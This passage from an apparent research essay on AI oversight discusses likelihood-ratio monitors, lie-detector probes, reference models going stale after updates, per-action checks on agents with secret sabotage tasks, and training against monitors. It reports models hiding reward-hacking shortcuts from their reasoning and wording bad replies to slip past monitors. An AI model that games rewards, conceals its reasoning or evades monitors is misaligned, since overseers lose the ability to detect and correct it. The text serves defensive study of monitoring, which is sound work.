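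It may be better to use the monitored model's own knowledge. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes, trained mostly on unrelated lies, distinguished censored answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest. They did this without a reference model that had the correct information, which suggests that the monitored models represented the falsehoods differently from statements they believed. The researchers still needed an outside model to label the test answers.

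Even this wouldn't catch a false claim that the monitored model and the reference models all learned as true. Only evidence from outside the models, such as a reliable document or an expert's judgment, can show that the claim is false.

### References that go out of date

Developers update their models often, and an update can make a reference obsolete. Suppose a monitor divides the probability that the monitored model assigns to a reply by the probability that a clean reference assigns to it. An update then changes the model's writing style, making its typical tokens 2% more probable than under the reference. Over a 300-token reply, the ratio grows to 1.02³⁰⁰, or about 380. A monitor with a threshold of 100 would routinely flag ordinary replies of this length.

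The problem is less severe when the ratio has a skewed reference in the numerator and the monitored model in the denominator. The 1/k limit on false alarms then holds after any update to the monitored model, as long as the monitor computes the denominator with the current version. The old reference may still miss more bad replies than it did before the update.

Lie detectors can flag many more honest replies when their training data differs from the data they monitor. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, trained probes to flag deceptive replies for expert review. At 90% recall, a probe trained on the same kind of data it monitored flagged 0.3% of honest replies from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 1.9% from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Probes trained on other collections of lies flagged 3.7% to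 14% of the honest Llama replies and 43% to 67% of the honest Qwen replies.

They also trained a probe on text by other models and applied it to an 8-billion-parameter model's own writing. At high recall, it flagged more than half of the truthful replies. This test is closer to an update, because the source of the text changed while the task stayed the same. The size of the effect may differ for likelihood ratios, since these were activation probes.

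Operators can deal with this by rebuilding the references and resetting the threshold after each update. Retraining a small set of extra parameters on the new model takes fairly little compute. A skewed reference made with a prompt needs no retraining, but the operator still has to check that the new model responds to the prompt in the same way.

Rebuilding is riskier for a clean reference. If the update introduced a backdoor, a reference copied from the updated model will have it too, and its effect will cancel out in the likelihood ratio. An old reference remains independent of the update but causes more false alarms. An operator could use a rebuilt pair for everyday monitoring and keep the old model for periodic audits, such as the betting test for changes in behavior.

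### A single decisive action

An agent can delete a database with one short command. A sequential test doesn't help, because the damage is done before there is a second reply. The command itself may also provide little evidence, because the same words can delete a test database or the only copy of a company's records.

Cooney and colleagues point out that even after an action has happened, it may be hard to tell whether it was dangerous or a mistake that is unlikely to happen again. A model that deleted the database because of a hidden goal will probably try something else, while one that misread a file name may not. A single likelihood ratio can't distinguish these cases, since a careless model and a malicious one might both assign the command a high probability.

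The best response is to check each action before it takes effect, using everything before it. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues tested this on SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated tasks in which some agents had secret instructions to do something the user hadn't requested. After each tool call, they added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared a probe's scores for "yes" and "no". A second model labeled which steps served the secret task. Every step from the first of these onward counted as positive, so the test measured whether the probe could recognize an agent that had begun misbehaving, as well as individual harmful actions.

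The strongest probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The difference was larger at low false positive rates, which matter to operators. At a 1% rate, the best probe on a 397-billion-parameter Qwen agent flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the positive steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3, another large model. It also flagged more than a method using the agent's own log-probabilities of admitting or denying misconduct.

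These agents were told to carry out the secret task, and an instruction may leave clearer traces in their activations than a goal learned in training. Cooney and colleagues found that lies a model was trained to tell were harder to detect than lies it was prompted to tell, and the same could be true of sabotage.

A 1% false positive rate is also high for a long task. If errors are independent, an honest agent that takes 50 steps has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. An operator can reduce false alarms by using a sensitive threshold only for irreversible actions. If one action in 1,000 is irreversible, flagging 10% of those adds one review for every 10,000 actions. The system can hold a flagged action until someone approves it, so a false alarm briefly delays the task rather than making it fail.

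### Training against the monitor

If a model is trained to get lower scores after a monitor has found bad replies, it may learn to behave better, or just as badly in ways the monitor doesn't detect.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes an example from a small training run that was not part of any production model. The run penalized the model for taking shortcuts, such as exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded. By mistake, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the course of training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions.

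The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. Someone who judged the first run only by the model's reasoning would have concluded that training was fixing the problem.

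A model's ability to control its reasoning may also go unnoticed for a while. Cheng (2026) notes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling its reasoning, but that the benchmark for this ability didn't exist when Google released the model.

The same thing could happen with a likelihood ratio. If developers penalize replies that score high against a skewed reference, a model can avoid the penalty by wording bad behavior so that both references give it similar probability. This might defeat only that monitor. But if training makes bad replies follow nearly the same distribution as good ones, the total variation limit lowers the recall of every monitor that sees only the text, including those not used in training.

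The best safeguard is to keep the monitor's score out of the training reward. Developers can still use alarms to find and fix the cause of a problem, such as a grader that rewards shortcuts. They also have to be careful about using the monitor indirectly, because repeatedly choosing the model version with the fewest alarms favors versions with problems the monitor can't detect, even if no training step uses the score.

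As a compromise, the lie-detection experiments by Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues use a detector only to decide which replies trusted reviewers should examine. The model then learns from the resulting preferences, with a KL penalty to discourage large changes in its replies. Keeping the detector out of this later reinforcement learning makes the model less likely to learn activations that evade it.

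The researchers set the detector to catch 99% of the deceptive replies in the fine-tuning data. After training, 34% of the replies from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model were deceptive and undetected, compared with 14% for a 405-billion-parameter model. The improvement with size is encouraging, but both figures are far higher than one would expect from a 1% miss rate. A developer who uses a monitor in training therefore needs a separate way to measure the remaining deception, such as having trusted reviewers check a random sample of the replies the monitor did not flag.
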